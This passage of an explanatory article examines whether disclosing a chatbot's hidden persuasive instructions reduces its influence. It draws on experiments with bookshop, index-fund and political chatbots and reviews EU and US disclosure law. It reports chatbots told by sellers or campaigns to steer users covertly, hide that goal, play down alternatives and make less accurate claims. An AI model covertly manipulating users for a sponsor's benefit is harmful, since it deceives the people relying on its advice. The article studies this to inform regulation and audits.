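A "Sponsored" label doesn't reveal what the seller has told the chatbot to do, or how the chatbot plays down the other books. The shoppers had also read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, but Salvi and colleagues suspect that they never connected this with the chatbot's arguments. Some evidence supports this. After the researchers explained everything at the end, people who had seen the labels gave up their books for cash about as often as those who hadn't, which suggests that the explanation still told them something new. In the political experiment, by contrast, people read the actual instructions, and DISARM highlighted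 the phrases meant to sway them.

The instruction to hide the goal may have been what mattered. Only the political notice quoted such an instruction, and people may react strongly to learning that someone planned to deceive them. Participants who read the notice did feel slightly more deceived. But everyone who saw the instruction also saw the goal and the method, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate its effect from theirs. DISARM doesn't resolve this either, because its users also learned that the chatbot had hidden aims.

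The cases differ in how much a suspicious person can do without checking the advice. In the political experiment and in DISARM, people could fall back on the belief they started with, while the shoppers and investors had to pick something and had no earlier choice to return to. The difficulty of checking doesn't explain the pattern by itself. The investors had to compare two kinds of fee, which is hard, but the political chatbot made about two factual claims in every message, and few people could have checked those during a short chat either.

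This explanation also fits the weak effect of warnings about flattery, but the evidence for it is indirect. It fits less well with the warning that Costello and colleagues gave participants before a conversation about a conspiracy theory. They could also have kept their old belief, yet the warning made little measurable difference. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

How researchers measured influence may also matter. A small doubt can move a slider from 70 to 64, but it will change a choice between two books only if the shopper was nearly undecided. A notice could therefore make customers more doubtful without changing many purchases.

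The experiments rule out some simpler explanations. The political disclosure can't have worked by revealing that the speaker was an AI, because almost everyone already knew that. And people probably didn't already know about the bank's bonus, since the comparison group had no reason to think a bank was involved.

Researchers could test the remaining explanations with the fund task. One group would learn that the bank earns a bonus, and a second would learn that it earns the bonus on Provider A. A third would read that the bank had told its chatbot to recommend Provider A whether or not it was better, and a fourth would read this and also see an instruction to hide it. If investors also rated both funds before and after the chat, the researchers could see whether a notice creates doubts too weak to change the choice.

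### What the law requires

Many rules on chatbots concern identity. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which became applicable on 2 August 2026, chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The identity label in the political experiment followed this rule and had no effect on persuasion. Almost everyone recognised the chatbot without a label, so the exception for obvious cases might apply. The rule is more useful for telephone calls and other settings where a machine can pass for a person. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their result doesn't apply to AI-generated posts in a social media feed, which readers may not recognise as such.

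Since February 2025, Article 5 of the same act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the technique must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban doesn't depend on people reading a notice. But a bank whose chatbot steers people into a slightly worse savings plan could argue that no customer suffers significant harm. A regulator might answer that the customers' combined losses are large.

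The EU's political advertising regulation (2024/900) comes closer to an intent disclosure. Political advertisements must carry a label and name their sponsor. If the advertiser uses personal data to choose its audience, recipients must also be able to learn the main criteria. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say the regulation doesn't govern chatbots, but they think it would be a better model for persuasive AI than rules about identity. It would also have to extend beyond politics to cover a bank's sales chatbot.

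In May 2023, a staff lawyer at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that people may trust a machine's answers too much because it seems impartial. The warning appeared in *The Luring Test: AI and the engineering of consumer trust*, a post on the agency's business blog, which advised companies that people should know when a commercial relationship is steering an AI's answer towards a product. The post was guidance and never had the force of law. The agency removed it in 2025, along with many other posts from the same period, so companies no longer have a plain statement of what the FTC expects. The ban on deceptive practices that the post interpreted is still in force, and the FTC could still bring a case against a company that hides such steering.

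A stronger proposal for financial advice also failed. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American investment firms, had proposed extending its conflict-of-interest rules to the algorithms that firms use. *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew the proposal in 2025 after industry opposition. Advisers' existing duties to their clients still apply.

State laws also deal mostly with identity. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Another, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to identify themselves if a reasonable person could mistake them for human. Utah goes further for mental health chatbots, which must clearly identify any product advertisement and disclose any sponsorship. The sponsorship rule does address motives,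 but it resembles the labels that had little effect in the bookshop.

None of these laws requires a bank to tell customers what it has instructed its chatbot to sell, and few companies are likely to volunteer the information. People who saw the political chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it, while those who saw only the identity label did not. A campaign that disclosed its instructions would therefore face disapproval that a secretive competitor avoids. This is one argument for making intent disclosures compulsory, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that someone must be able to audit them.

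Other researchers would rather regulate the advice itself. Fabian Herweg, a co-author of the index-fund experiment, says providers should have to keep AI advice aligned with customers' interests, backed by monitoring and audits (University of Bayreuth, 2026). The experiment gives this some support, since investors who knew of the bank's interest still followed its bad advice. But it doesn't show that disclosure can't work, because those investors never saw the chatbot's instructions. Salvi and colleagues suggest similar remedies, including independent audits of chatbots' instructions and a separation between recommending and selling.

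Audits are also more practical than notices because a regulator who can read the instructions needs to check them only once for all of a bank's customers, whereas a notice works only if each customer reads it and knows what to do next. But reading the instructions won't reveal a slant the model acquired in training. To find that, auditors would have to test whether the model's recommendations change when the bank's profits do.

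### When the advice is good

A warning can weaken a chatbot's influence when the chatbot is right as well as when it is wrong. Suppose a warning halved the influence of the bank's chatbot in the fund experiment in both cases. The share of customers who chose correctly would fall from 79% to 71% if the bank's fund suited 80% of them, but rise from 46% to 55% if it suited only 20%. Such a warning helps customers on average only if the bank's fund is wrong for nearly half of them or more.

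In politics, it is harder to decide whether a warning has protected people or kept them from learning something. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments might also want to use chatbots to inform the public, and that disclosing this intent would make those chatbots less effective too. The answer depends largely on whether the chatbot's claims are accurate. Their experiment took its persuasive instructions from earlier research by Hackenburg and colleagues. In that research, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time under these instructions, compared with 78% under others, so readers would have had good reason to become more sceptical of it.

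Suspicion can also spread to other machines. After Smith and colleagues revealed what their chatbot had been doing, participants trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start. Those who had used DISARM lost more of their belief that such assistants have users' best interests in mind. Some of that loss of trust may be a sensible correction, but it also affects assistants that don't deceive users, much as a deceptive advertisement costs other companies business.

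A more specific notice might avoid some of this damage. Next to the chatbot's recommendation, the bank could state that it earns more from the five-year plan than from a one-year account, and that it has told the chatbot to suggest that plan first. Customers would have a reason to compare the plan with others, but no new reason to doubt what the chatbot tells them about exchange rates. A link to independent figures for both accounts would help them make the comparison.
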